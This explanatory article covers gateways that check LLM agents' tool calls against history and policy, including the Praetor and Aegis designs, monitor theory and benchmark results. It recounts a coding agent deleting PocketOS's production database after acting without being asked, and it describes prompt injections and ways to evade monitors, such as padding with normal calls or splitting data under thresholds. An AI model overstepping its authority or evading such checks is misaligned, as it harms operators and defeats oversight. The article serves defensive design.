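# Behavioral firewalls and shield models for LLM agents: checking tool calls against history and policy before they run

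## How agents call tools, and what a check before execution does

An LLM agent is a large language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action and reading the result until it finishes a task. It acts through tools, which are ordinary software such as a database query, a payment function or an email client. A tool call is the model's structured request to use a tool, containing the tool's name and arguments, such as `send_email` with a recipient and a body. Because a call can move money or delete files, developers have begun to place a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway checks each call against a policy, which is a set of rules for which calls may run, and blocks forbidden calls before they take effect.

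A behavioral firewall is a gateway that allows only tool calls that fit a profile of the agent's normal behavior. A shield model is a model, or a system built around one, that judges another agent's proposed actions against a policy. Both can use the trace, which is the ordered record of the agent's calls in one session, so both can catch a harmful sequence even when each call looks harmless. Most of the published work dates from 2025 and 2026, and most of the measurements come from the systems' own designers.

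### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the Claude developer documentation, describes the usual tool-calling loop. The application sends the model a user's message and a list of tools, each with a schema that defines its arguments. When the model needs a tool, it ends its response with one or more tool calls. Each call has an identifier, a name and an input object, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*. The application runs the tool, labels the output with the call's identifier and sends the conversation back to the model. This repeats until a response contains no tool calls.

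*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026), a paper on a behavioral firewall named Praetor, describes a customer-service agent with the tools `read_ticket`, `write_summary` and `send_email`. Such an agent could also have an `issue_refund` tool; OpenAI's guide to function calling (another name for tool calling) suggests refunds for lost orders as one use. When a customer writes that a parcel never arrived, the model emits a `read_ticket` call with the ticket number. The agent framework (the library code that drives the loop) finds the function of that name, runs it and returns the customer's words as text. The model then calls `write_summary`, perhaps `issue_refund` with an order number and an amount, and then `send_email` to tell the customer the outcome.

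Dispatch is the step where the framework matches the name in a tool call to a function and runs it. In OpenAI's sample code, if the name is `send_email`, the program passes the address and text supplied by the model to the mail function. The code rejects unknown names but doesn't check whether the email should be sent.

That makes dispatch a natural place for a check. Until then, the call is only data and has changed nothing outside the conversation. The data also has a fixed form, so a program can compare a refund amount with a limit without interpreting prose. Dang adds that a defender cannot trust the model, because an attacker may have manipulated it, but the model's output reaches outside services only through dispatch.

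Agent frameworks already let developers check a tool call before it runs. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, a developer can register a function that receives the tool name, the arguments and a session identifier, and that can allow the call, block it or change its input. Anthropic specifies for its coding agent, Claude Code, that this function runs after the model has created the arguments and before the call goes ahead. OpenAI's "tool guardrails" work in much the same way. The session identifier matters because it lets the check look up what the agent has done so far.

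A model can put several calls into one response, so a check that depends on order has to process them one at a time. Some tools also run outside the developer's code. Anthropic runs its web search, web fetch and code execution tools on its own servers, and the application usually sees such a call only after it has run, so a gateway inside the application cannot stop it.

### Where harmful calls come from

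In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in data that the agent will read, so that the agent acts for the attacker. This can work because a tool's result enters the same conversation as the user's request, also as text, and the model can't reliably treat the request as an order and the result as mere content. In Dang's example, a ticket contains an instruction to skip the summary and send an email to an outside address. The attacker needs only a place to put text that the agent will read, such as a support ticket, a web page or the output of a compromised service, and doesn't need access to the model or its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text written to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency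 payments.

An agent can also overstep its task with no attacker present. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, in one call to the company's cloud provider, according to PocketOS founder Jer Crane (Live Science, *'I violated every principle I was given'*). The agent had run into a credentials problem while working in a staging environment (a copy of the system used for testing) and tried to fix it without being asked. It used an access token that was intended for a limited function but in practice granted broad permissions (Techzine, *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*).

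It is hard to establish which source matters more in practice. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), a paper on another gateway, ranks accidental harm as the most common kind of incident, ahead of deliberate attack. But it cites two benchmarks for this, not records of what has gone wrong in deployment, so the ranking is plausible but unproven.

PocketOS had written rules into its agent's prompt, but they did not prevent the deletion. One of them, according to the agent's written explanation, which Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reproduces from Crane's post, forbids destructive git commands unless the user requests them (git is a tool for managing versions of code). Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the model had to infer that the same caution applied. The model wrote its explanation afterwards, which makes it weak evidence of why the model acted, but the rule failed whatever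 the reason. In The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, Crane concluded that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

A tool call caused by prompt injection can look the same at dispatch as one the agent makes by mistake. A gateway that holds back a $5,000 refund on a $50 order does not need to know which it is. But the protection lasts better against mistakes, because an attacker can study the gateway and try again with a different call.

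### Filters, permissions and sandboxes

Developers have other controls, and each leaves a decision open that a check at dispatch can take.

Filters examine the text that goes into a model or comes out of it. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) presents PromptGuard 2, a small classifier in Meta's open-source security toolkit that scans prompts and web pages for typical attack phrasing. If it misses an instruction, it does not check whether the resulting call fits the user's task. Dang tested a different filter, PromptArmor, and found that 1.5% of direct injections succeeded against it, compared with 75% of attempts to extract data over several steps. Dang was testing a rival approach and concedes that a prompt filter works at an earlier stage, so the figures show the limits of such a filter more than its overall quality. Filters also may not run at every step.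 In OpenAI's framework, input filters run only for the first agent in a chain and output filters only for the agent that produces the final answer, which leaves the tool calls in between to other checks.

Permissions determine which tools and data an agent can access with its credentials. The customer-service agent needs permission to issue refunds, but having that permission doesn't show that the refund on a given ticket is due. At PocketOS, the token gave more access than intended, and no later step checked the call.

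A sandbox, such as a container or a virtual machine, limits what running code can access, but an agent can still do harm within those limits. In Yang's example, an agent sends out a customer database over a network connection that the sandbox permits. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026), which describes a gateway for agents that run on a developer's own computer, points out that a shell inside a container can still execute the wrong command. Yang and Aravind both present their gateways as additions to sandboxes, not replacements.

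### Four possible verdicts

The simplest gateway either allows or blocks each call. If it allows the call, the framework runs the tool as usual. If it blocks the call, the tool does not run and the agent receives an error instead of a result. Praetor formats this error like an ordinary result so that the agent's existing error handling can deal with it.

When a call is neither clearly fine nor clearly wrong, a gateway can ask a human. OpenAI's framework then pauses the run before executing the tool and gives the application a saved state. Once a person approves or rejects the call, the same run resumes, even much later. For the customer-service agent, refunds above some amount are an obvious case for approval. In research on emails with hidden instructions, the security company Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and changes to vendor details (reported in Infosecurity Magazine's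 *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, October 2026). Reviewing calls takes a person's time, and an agent that waits for approval at every step saves little work.

A gateway can also withhold a call and advise the agent on what would be acceptable. Anthropic gives the example of a check in Claude Code that blocks edits to protected files and tells the agent why, so that it can change its approach. Yang's AgentTrust proposes specific repairs. For example, when an agent tries to make a file writable by everyone, AgentTrust suggests a setting that lets only the owner write to it.

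Systems differ in the verdicts they use. Aravind uses allow, deny and ask. Yang uses allow, warn, block and review, where a warning still lets the action run and a review sends it to a human or to a further policy. If Yang's checking program crashes or cannot reach the language model it consults, the verdict is review, so a fault never silently allows the action.

A check can block a tool call only if it happens before the call runs. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes a test in which hidden instructions in an email led the agent Manus to run the researchers' code, and the warning to its owner appeared only after the code had run. A patch has since fixed the vulnerability.

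### Counting the errors

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent carries out the harmful action. If testers plant instructions in 200 tickets and the agent sends money or data to the attacker in 6 of those runs, the rate is 3%. The rate means little unless it is compared with the rate for the same agent without a gateway, because some attacks fail even when nothing blocks them. In Dang's tests of three structured workflows, 79% of attacks succeeded with no firewall, so about a fifth would have failed whatever the defense.

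The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a check flags, and it depends heavily on what counts as an item. Suppose 100 harmless tickets produce 1,000 calls, and the gateway wrongly flags 20 of them. The rate is 2% per call, but 20% per trace if each flagged call belongs to a different ticket.

The benign task failure rate is the share of harmless tasks that fail because the gateway blocked a call they needed. If the agent completes 15 of those 20 tickets by another permitted route and fails the other 5, the rate is 5%. Customers notice these failures, but neither of the false positive rates measures them directly.

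Long tasks make the gap wider. If a gateway wrongly flags each harmless call with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one wrong flag in a task of *n* calls is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At *p* = 2%, that is about 18% for ten calls and 45% for thirty. The formula is only a guide because real errors are not independent. A gateway that misjudges one kind of refund will misjudge all refunds of that kind.

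An evaluation of a gateway should report both the attacks it misses and the harmless requests it blocks, because a gateway that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Chennabasappa and colleagues set PromptGuard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then measured the share of attacks it caught in a private English test set. The larger version of PromptGuard 2 caught 97.5%, compared with 21.2% for its predecessor. The two scored almost the same on a measure that averages over all thresholds.

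A check with more than two possible verdicts can also be partly wrong. Aravind submitted 14 calls to AgentWall and got the expected verdict on 13. The exception was a command to delete a temporary folder, which AgentWall should have sent to the user for approval. It refused the command instead because a rule against wiping the whole disk matched the first characters of the folder's path, an error that a count of blocked attacks would not reveal.

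### What a builder has to settle

The builder of a gateway for the customer-service agent must decide what history it keeps. A per-call filter checks only the arguments of `issue_refund`, whereas a stateful check also considers earlier events, such as whether the agent has read the ticket. The builder also needs a source for the policy. It can come from recordings of normal runs, rules an engineer writes, or the company's refund policy, which is written for human staff and uses terms like "reasonable" that no program can test as written.

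The check must then apply the policy to each call. Dang uses a precomputed table to get an answer in bounded time without querying an outside service. Yang runs fixed rules first and can pass ambiguous cases to a language model, which may account for more of the context but takes longer and costs money each time.

Telling a blocked agent exactly why its call was refused helps an uncompromised agent correct itself, but it also helps an attacker who is steering the agent learn where the limits are. Even a refusal without a reason reveals some information. After a block, Praetor leaves the session where it was, which allows a harmless retry but, as Dang acknowledges, also lets an attacker probe the same point repeatedly.

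Tests have to cover both ordinary tickets and planted ones, including attacks by people who know how the gateway works. The builder must repeat the tests when the tools or the refund rules change, and must run the gateway where the agent can't edit or bypass it.

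## Deciding what the check must remember

A gateway for the customer-service agent can check only the amount of a refund, or it can also check the refunds the agent has already paid. This choice limits which rules the gateway can enforce, however well written they are.

### Two histories, one call

A per-call filter is a function *f*(*c*) that takes the current call *c* and returns allow or block. A stateful check is a function *g*(*m*, *c*), where *m* is a summary of *h*, the history of earlier events in the session. The gateway keeps this summary and updates it as the session goes on. It can be anything from a single bit to the whole history.

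Suppose the policy allows a call *c* after one history, *h*₁, and forbids it after another, *h*₂. A per-call filter receives the same input in both cases, so it returns the same verdict and either blocks legitimate work after *h*₁ or allows a violation after *h*₂. A better pattern or a more capable model would not help, because the input doesn't show which history occurred. A stateful check fails in the same way if it summarizes *h*₁ and *h*₂ identically. The summary must therefore differ whenever two histories require different verdicts on some later call, but it can leave out everything else.

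If each call to `issue_refund` is limited to $500, an agent can still pay out $1,200 in three refunds of $400, because each call passes the check. A gateway that caps the session total at $1,000 allows the first two, records $800 and blocks the third. Lowering the per-call limit doesn't solve the problem, because *n* refunds at a limit of *L* still add up to *nL*. If a session can be any length, only a limit of zero guarantees the cap. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), which analyzes what run-time monitors can do, describes the general trade-off. A monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the looser one, but it may stop harmless runs too, and in the extreme case it allows nothing.

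A running total needs more care than a fixed limit. If the gateway counts a refund only when the payment tool reports success, it may allow a second refund while the first is still in progress. It is safer to count the refund when allowing the call and subtract it if the payment fails. Refund totals should also be kept per customer, because a session cap does not stop a customer who opens three tickets and collects $400 in each of three sessions.

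The order of calls can matter as much as the amounts. Suppose the company requires Dang's customer-service agent to write a summary before sending any email. If two sessions contain the same `send_email` call but the agent skipped the summary in one of them, the gateway can tell which call is acceptable only from the history. It needs just one bit of memory, which it sets when the agent writes a summary and clears when the agent reads a new ticket.

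In Dang's version the email goes to an attacker's outside address, so a list of permitted recipients might catch it without any memory of earlier calls. But a customer-service agent routinely writes to outside addresses, so it is more useful to check that the recipient is the customer on the ticket, which depends on what the agent read earlier.

### When the current call is enough

A per-call filter is sufficient when the policy's verdict on a call doesn't depend on the history. For example, if an agent must never delete a storage volume, the gateway can enforce that by checking only the current call. Such a rule could have stopped the PocketOS deletion, provided the gateway recognized the request as a volume deletion. Per-call filters are also easy to run because they need no session store, lose nothing in a restart, and let a tester reproduce any verdict from the call alone.

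A check can also rely on memory that another system keeps. If it looks up how much of an order the company has already refunded, it can catch a repeated refund even though the gateway stores nothing. By the definition above, this check is stateful, and the order database holds the summary.

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, present a developed per-call design. Their gateway, Aegis, handles each call in three stages:

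- **Extraction.** Aegis collects every string in the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting and up to 10,000 strings. If it has to cut this short, it flags the call as suspicious, so an attacker gains nothing by burying a command deeper.
- **Scanning.** It compares the strings with 22 patterns in seven categories, among them SQL injection (hostile database commands placed inside a query), sensitive files and leaks of personal data. The content of the arguments counts for more than the tool's name, which makes it harder to disguise a dangerous tool with a harmless label.
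- **Policy.** It checks the call against rules in JSON Schema, a standard notation for the permitted form of structured data. One sample rule rejects queries that contain words such as `DELETE` or `DROP`. As printed, the rule lists these words only in capitals, so a lower-case query would pass it and the scanner would have to catch the attack.

A policy violation blocks the call. A high-risk call that breaks no policy waits up to five minutes for a person to decide.

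Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in Yuan and colleagues' own test. It also wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them database queries with an "or" condition, which resembles a common form of SQL injection. The error rate would be much higher for an agent that often needs such queries, and might be zero for one that never queries a database. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls on a local installation, which is small compared with the second or more a language model often takes to respond.

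The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because Yuan and colleagues built the attacks from the same documented techniques that the patterns are designed to detect. They acknowledge that Aegis may miss new variants. The attack categories, such as SQL injection and access to sensitive files, also concern content visible in a single call, so the test provides little evidence about attacks that spread the harm over several calls.

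One of Aegis's patterns has the same weakness as the refund limit. It flags a payload over 5 kilobytes sent to an external address, and in the paper's example it stops 12 kilobytes of customer records. If the records were split into three messages of 4 kilobytes, each would stay below the threshold, although the separate pattern for personal data might still catch them. Dang later found that 35% of multi-step attempts to extract data succeeded against Aegis.

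Dang classes Aegis as stateless, which is only roughly true. Requests to Aegis carry a session identifier, but the simplified code in the Aegis paper uses only the tool name and arguments to decide. Outside that decision, Aegis needs memory to limit each agent to 100 requests a minute and to revoke an agent's access after repeated violations. Dang also reports that Aegis keeps a seven-day statistical baseline of how often events occur. Yuan and colleagues do not describe this baseline and list behavioral profiling as future work, so it may be specific to the release Dang tested. Such a baseline can reveal an unusual number of emails, but not that an email came before the summary.

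### Kinds of memory

A builder who needs history can keep it in several forms, and many gateways will combine them.

| Memory | What it can express | What it costs | What it forgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counters | Caps and rate limits, such as $1,000 of refunds per session | One number for each limit and each session or customer | The order of events, and anything it does not count |
| The last few calls | Short-range order, such as a summary just before an email | A short list per session | Everything before the window, including how often a call has repeated |
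| An automaton state | Order over any distance, such as no email after a file read | One current state per session, plus the work of designing or learning the states | Any difference between histories that lead to the same state |
| Labels on data | Where data came from and where it may go | Tracking through every tool and through the agent itself | Harm that moves no protected data, such as deleting a file |
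| The full transcript | Any rule about the recorded events of the session | Storage and reading time that grow with the session | Other sessions, and actions that bypass the gateway |

A check with a short window has little to remember, but an attacker can evade it by making enough harmless calls first. Dang tested this with attacks that made three normal calls and then a harmful one. When Praetor's profile used a window of one earlier call, all of these attacks succeeded. With a window of two, 45% succeeded, and with three, none did. A window of three isn't safe in general, because an attacker can start with more normal calls. Widening the window from three to five also raised the benign task failure rate from 2.0% to 7.1%, because the recorded runs were spread over more distinct histories and some legitimate ones became too rare for the profile to keep.

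A check limited to a fixed window of recent calls can't measure repetition that runs longer than the window. With a window of three calls, an agent that has called `read_ticket` 100 times in a row looks the same as one that has called it four times. Dang acknowledges this gap in Praetor and recommends adding rate limits, which count calls.

An automaton can also count, but enforcing the $1,000 cap with a separate state for each possible total in cents would take 100,001 states. Schneider instead stores the state in ordinary variables, with a condition for each permitted step, so the cap needs only one variable and one comparison. He expects practical security policies to need only modest storage, as both rules for the customer-service agent do.

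The gateway can also attach labels to data rather than track calls. When the agent reads a confidential record, the gateway labels the result, and anything derived from that record inherits the label. A call that would send labeled data to an outsider fails the check. However, the gateway cannot observe which parts of the language model's input went into an email. A cautious gateway therefore has to label everything the agent writes after reading the record, which amounts to the rule "no email after a confidential read".

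Schneider gives a more basic reason for this caution. Whether one value reveals another depends on what would have happened in other possible runs, but a monitor sees only the actual run. It can therefore only enforce a stricter rule that blocks some harmless behavior along with the leak. In Dang's comparison with Fides, a research system that uses such labels, Fides blocks explicit data theft if the labels are accurate, but confidentiality labels do not stop an injected instruction to delete a file.

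If the check keeps the full transcript, its designers don't have to decide in advance what to discard, but the check must interpret the transcript for every call. If a language model does this, the transcript may also expose it to text planted by an attacker.

Whatever form the memory takes, the agent must not be able to change it, which Schneider makes a condition of enforcement. For example, a cap on refunds is ineffective if the agent can use shell access to edit the file that stores its refund total.

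### What blocking can enforce

A check that remembers every past step still cannot enforce some rules. Schneider studies monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it before a step that would break the policy. He models such a monitor as a security automaton, which has states and a transition function. The function takes the current state and the program's next step and gives the possible next states. If there are none, the monitor stops the program.

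Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send a message after it has read a file. The automaton needs two states. It starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. From then on, every step keeps it there except sending, which has no transition. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that the rule holds only if the definition of sending includes them all. For an agent, that means `send_email`, web requests and any shell command that can reach the network.

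Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something bad never happens. Violations of these rules are final. Formally, if a run σ breaks a safety property, there is a number *i* such that every run that begins with the first *i* steps of σ also breaks it. The monitor is limited to these rules because it has no access to future steps and the program might stop at any moment. It must therefore never let through a sequence that already breaks the rule, even if a later step might repair it, and it must reject a bad run after finitely many steps.

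The refund cap and the email rule are both safety properties. Once an agent has paid out $1,200, no later call can undo its breach of the $1,000 cap. Basin (2012) makes the general point that history-based access rules are safety properties.

"The booking must eventually be made" is a different kind of rule, called a liveness property, which means that any finite trace can be extended to satisfy it. However long a travel agent program has searched without booking, it could still book next, so no call definitely breaks the rule. A gateway also can't create a booking by blocking other calls. Schneider gives the example of a seller whom a customer has paid. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except provide the service, but the seller can still do nothing. An LLM agent can likewise stop calling tools.

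Adding a deadline makes the rule a safety property but doesn't always make it enforceable. If the agent must book within an hour, the gateway can't keep the hour from passing, but if it must book before making more than ten other calls, the gateway can block the eleventh. Schneider draws the same distinction between limits in seconds and limits in steps. Blocking the eleventh call formally upholds the rule, but the traveler may still have no booking.

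### Withholding and inserting calls

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) compares four kinds of monitor to see what a monitor gains if it can do more than stop a program. A truncation automaton can only halt the program, as in Schneider's model. A suppression automaton can also drop individual actions and let the program continue, as a gateway does when it blocks a call. An insertion automaton can halt the program or add actions of its own, and an edit automaton can do all three.

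The gain from dropping and inserting actions depends on how closely the monitor must follow the program. Under precise enforcement, a monitor has to let each action of a compliant run through before it considers the next one. If the program can also attempt any sequence of actions, as an LLM agent can, all four kinds of monitor enforce exactly the safety properties, so being able to drop or insert actions adds nothing.

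Effective enforcement allows actions to be delayed or changed, as long as a compliant run still has an equivalent outcome. Under this definition, an edit automaton can enforce any property of finite runs. It holds back every action until the sequence so far satisfies the property, then releases the held actions together. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a market where buyers must pay for the apples they take. When a buyer takes apples, the automaton holds back that action until the payment arrives, then releases both. If the buyer does something else first, the automaton issues a warning and aborts the transaction.

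The gateway cannot delay most tool calls this way, because the agent needs the result to choose its next step. If the gateway holds back `read_ticket`, the agent has nothing to summarize. Ligatti and colleagues say that precise enforcement is usually the right standard for interactive programs of this kind. Emails are an exception, since the agent rarely needs more than a confirmation. The gateway could put an email in an outbox, report it as queued and send it once the summary exists.

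In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker later extended the theory to programs that may never finish. They proved that edit automata can enforce every reasonable safety property and some liveness properties. But this proof again uses effective enforcement, so it helps an agent's gateway only where the gateway can delay calls or make calls itself.

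The gateway can hold a payment until the agent has reserved a room. This prevents payment without a booking, but it does not ensure that the agent makes the booking. To insert the missing reservation call itself, the gateway would need the hotel and the dates, and Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor cannot always supply the data an action needs.

A builder can instead put the guarantee in ordinary code around the agent. When the agent finishes, that code checks for a booking and, if there is none, restarts the agent or alerts a person. The gateway can support this with a safety rule that blocks `close_ticket` until a booking exists, so an agent that gives up cannot mark the job as done.

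## Learning permitted sequences from recorded runs

The states and transitions an automaton needs to enforce the order of tool calls can be learned from the agent's own past behavior. The builder records the agent during normal work, turns the recordings into a profile, and has the gateway block whatever doesn't fit. Nobody has to foresee an attack or write a rule. However, the gateway also blocks some legitimate work because it is rare, and it lets through any harmful sequence that resembles the recorded ones.

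### Profiling programs by their system calls

The idea is much older than LLM agents. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) proposed it to detect break-ins on Unix computers. They recorded system calls, a running program's requests to the operating system, such as `open` or `read`. A program does damage through system calls, much as an agent does through tool calls.

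Their profile lists which calls follow which at short distances. Take a window that looks three calls ahead, and this normal trace:

`open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close`

The call `open` occurs twice, so the profile records that the next call may be `read` or `getrlimit`, the second call after `open` is `mmap`, and the third may be `mmap` or `close`. To test a new trace, Forrest and colleagues slid the same window along it and counted the pairs missing from the profile. If `open` replaces the fourth call in the trace above, 4 of the altered trace's 18 pairs are missing from the profile, a mismatch of 22%.

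Most of the experiments used `sendmail`, a program that delivers email. The researchers sent it 112 artificial messages to cover as many normal variations as possible. These produced over 1.5 million system calls, but only about 1,500 profile entries with a window of six calls. The method depends on this regularity, because a profile that contained every possible sequence could never flag anything.

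Traces of other common programs differed from the `sendmail` profile by roughly 5 to 32%. Three successful attacks on `sendmail` and one on a printing program differed from the profile of the program they attacked by only 0.3 to 4.2%. A non-malicious fault, in which two accounts kept forwarding mail to each other, differed by 1.8%, so a threshold low enough to catch the weakest attack would also have flagged the fault. The team analyzed its traces after the fact and set no threshold, so the experiments don't measure how often a blocking system would raise false alarms.

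Forrest and colleagues ignored the calls' arguments. They also expected to miss intrusions that produce only normal calls, such as the use of another person's account.

They attributed the regularity to the program's code, which is mostly static and makes system calls at fixed places. In an LLM agent, the model chooses each call anew instead of following such code, so any regularity has to come from the agent's job. Dang therefore designed Praetor for agents with one narrow role and a small, stable set of tools.

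### From recordings to an automaton

Praetor extends the Unix method by checking each call's arguments as well as its name. It also blocks a call that doesn't fit, rather than scoring the trace afterwards.

A separate program, the profiler, first reads the recorded traces and creates a state for each combination of a tool name and the names of up to *w* calls before it (3 by default). An email sent after a summary and an email sent straight after reading a ticket therefore belong to different states. Whenever one state follows another in a recording, the profiler adds an edge between them and stores the arguments of the call that led to the second state.

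From the stored arguments it derives a parameter guard for each edge. There are three kinds:

- For numbers, the guard accepts the range from the lowest to the highest recorded value, widened by 5% at each end. If the recorded refunds run from $12 to $180, it accepts $11.40 to $189.
- For arguments with a fixed set of values, such as a ticket category, it accepts only values from the recordings.
- For free text, an embedding model converts each recorded string into 384 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The profiler computes the average of these embeddings and the distance from it to the farthest recorded string. It adds a small margin to that distance, and the guard accepts any new string within the resulting radius.

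For sensitive text arguments, such as file paths, the profiler requires an exact match with a recorded value instead of using the radius. Finally, it prunes states with too little support in the recordings.

At runtime, the gateway tracks one current state per session. When the agent makes a call, the gateway looks for an edge from that state labeled with the call's tool name and tests the arguments against the guard. If both checks succeed, it forwards the call and moves to the next state. Otherwise, it blocks the call and stays in the current state.

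The lookup takes the same time regardless of the profile's size. Dang timed 10,000 calls for agents of three sizes and found a median delay of 2.2 milliseconds with 10 tools and 2.3 with 500. When a call contains free text, the embedding model accounts for about 1.6 milliseconds of the delay. In the same test, the delay of Aegis, the per-call gateway from the previous section, rose from 8.2 to 65.0 milliseconds.

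### A profile built by hand

A small example shows what such a profile allows. Suppose the recordings of the customer-service agent contain three kinds of run, each many times:

1. `read_ticket`, `write_summary`, `send_email`
2. `read_ticket`, `issue_refund`, `write_summary`, `send_email`
3. `read_ticket`, `write_summary`, `send_email`, `issue_refund`

In the third kind, the agent writes to the customer first and pays afterwards. No run contains two refunds. With *w* = 1, each state consists of the latest call and the one before it:

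| Latest call | Call before it | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|
| none (session start) | none | `read_ticket` |
| `read_ticket` | none | `write_summary`, `issue_refund` |
| `write_summary` | `read_ticket` | `send_email` |
| `issue_refund` | `read_ticket` | `write_summary` |
| `write_summary` | `issue_refund` | `send_email` |
| `send_email` | `write_summary` | `issue_refund` |
| `issue_refund` | `send_email` | nothing |

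If a planted instruction makes the agent try to send an email right after reading a ticket, the gateway blocks the call because its current state, where the latest call is `read_ticket`, has no edge for `send_email`. The gateway stays in that state, so an agent that recovers can still write the summary and then send a proper email.

The profile also allows runs that nobody recorded, such as `read_ticket`, `issue_refund`, `write_summary`, `send_email`, `issue_refund`. Each step is in the table, yet the agent issues two refunds. This happens because an email after a summary leads to the same state whether or not the agent has already issued a refund. With *w* = 2, the profile would distinguish these cases by the two calls before the email, which are a refund and a summary in one case and a ticket read and a summary in the other. Only an email after a ticket read and a summary could then lead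 to a refund.

Dang deliberately permits unrecorded combinations, because a gateway that allowed only exact copies of recorded runs would block far more harmless work. However, each additional combination also gives an attacker more options.

### What the window forgets

Once a session has had more than *w* calls, the state consists of the latest tool name and the *w* names before it. The verdict on the next call therefore depends on these *w* + 1 names, plus that call's own name and arguments. At the default setting that makes four names.

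Suppose an agent pays a refund and then writes a summary, sends an email, reads another ticket and writes another summary. After these four calls, the state no longer includes the refund. If any recording contains a refund after the same four tool names, the gateway will allow a second refund, and later a third. A limit on refunds per session needs a counter, however long the window is.

The state also contains no arguments from earlier calls, so a guard can compare a refund with those in the recordings, but not with the price of the order the agent looked up two calls ago. It also cannot check that an email goes to the customer on the ticket.

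Dang measured how window size affects both kinds of error. The payloads in the fourth column are those from the previous section, with three normal calls before a harmful one.

| Window *w* | Earlier names that count | Attack success, all five families | Attack success, three normal calls first | Benign task failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 15% | 100% | not given |
| 2 | 3 | 8.5% | 45% | not given |
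| 3 | 4 | 2.2% | 0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 5 | 2.1% | not given | 3.2% |
| 5 | 6 | 2.0% | not given | 7.1% |

Increasing the window *w* beyond three barely reduces attacks but blocks more harmless tasks, because it spreads the recordings over more states. For an agent with 15 tools, the upper limit on the number of states is 15⁴ = 50,625 at *w* = 3 and over 11 million at *w* = 5. The profile that Dang built from 500 traces had 450 states and 620 edges.

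The drop from 45% to zero is probably related to the length of the test payloads. With *w* = 3, the state after three calls contains the latest name and only two preceding names, so the session must have just begun. With *w* = 2, the state contains the same three names, but it can also occur in the middle of a long session, where the recordings may allow other calls. A window of three would have the same problem if the harmless beginning were longer.

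### A fault in the printed pruning rule

Anyone who rebuilds Praetor from the paper will run into a problem with pruning. The printed rule deletes every state with fewer than three recorded outgoing transitions, along with its edges, and repeats this until nothing changes. Only the start state is exempt.

The last state of a run has no outgoing transitions, so in the example above the rule deletes the refund after the email, however often the recordings contain it. The email state then has no outgoing transitions either, so the rule deletes it too and continues backwards until only the start remains. A gateway with that profile would block every first call. More generally, the rule as written would keep only states that lie on a loop or lead into one.

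The software Dang tested presumably works differently, since the paper elsewhere describes final states as part of the automaton. A rebuilt version could count how often the recordings enter a state instead of how often they leave it, or add an "end of session" marker to each trace and exempt that marker from pruning.

Raising the threshold removes more paths that an attacker could use, but it also removes more legitimate paths that the agent rarely takes.

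### How Dang tested Praetor

Dang based the attacks on a public benchmark, *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024). It has ten agents in ten scenarios, such as e-commerce and IT management, with 50 tasks, 20 normal tools and 400 attack tools. An attack succeeds if the agent uses the attacker's tools. A typical injected text is a command to carry out an instruction using only a named attack tool.

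A plain list of the agent's usual tools will block any new tool an attacker adds, without tracking earlier calls, so blocking such a tool is weak evidence that checking sequences helps. Dang therefore counted how many attempts at multi-step data theft failed only because the tool was absent from the profile. The share was 42% for a customer-service agent with 15 tools, 28% for a database administrator and 15% for an agent with 45 tools that automates an operating system. In the remaining cases, the profile contained the tool but not at that point in the sequence. So most of the attempts were blocked by checking the sequence, and the share was larger where the agent had more tools.

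Dang's version of the benchmark also gives each agent between 15 and 64 normal tools, compared with about two in the original. Two of the five attack families in the Praetor tests, multi-step exfiltration (data theft over several calls) and tool poisoning, do not appear under those names in the benchmark's own classification. With no firewall, 78.1% of Dang's indirect injections succeeded. When Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models without a defense, 62.45% succeeded against the most vulnerable one. Because the tests differ, the success rates in the two papers are not comparable. The useful comparison is between defenses within Dang's test.

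The harmless traces came from ToolBench, a collection of tasks that use real-world software interfaces. Dang used 400 of them to build the profile and kept 100 to test it. The attack tests consisted of 1,000 attempts for each attack family in each scenario. Average attack success in the three structured scenarios was as follows:

| Attack family | No firewall | Aegis | Praetor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
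| Direct injection | 86.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Indirect injection | 78.1% | 12.0% | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| Multi-step exfiltration | 89.5% | 35.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Tool poisoning | 68.3% | 6.0% | 3.0% | 1.1% |
| Memory manipulation | 72.8% | 9.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Average | 79.0% | 12.8% | 2.2% | 0.8% |

About two thirds of the difference between Aegis's and Praetor's averages comes from multi-step exfiltration, where a check with memory has its greatest advantage. The two are equal on direct injection. Combining them works best because they miss different attacks. Praetor detects calls that are out of sequence, while Aegis can detect suspicious content even when the call is in sequence.

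The comparison favors Praetor in that it had a profile made for each agent, while Dang ran Aegis in its standard configuration. Aegis lets operators write rules for a particular agent, and it might have stopped more with such rules.

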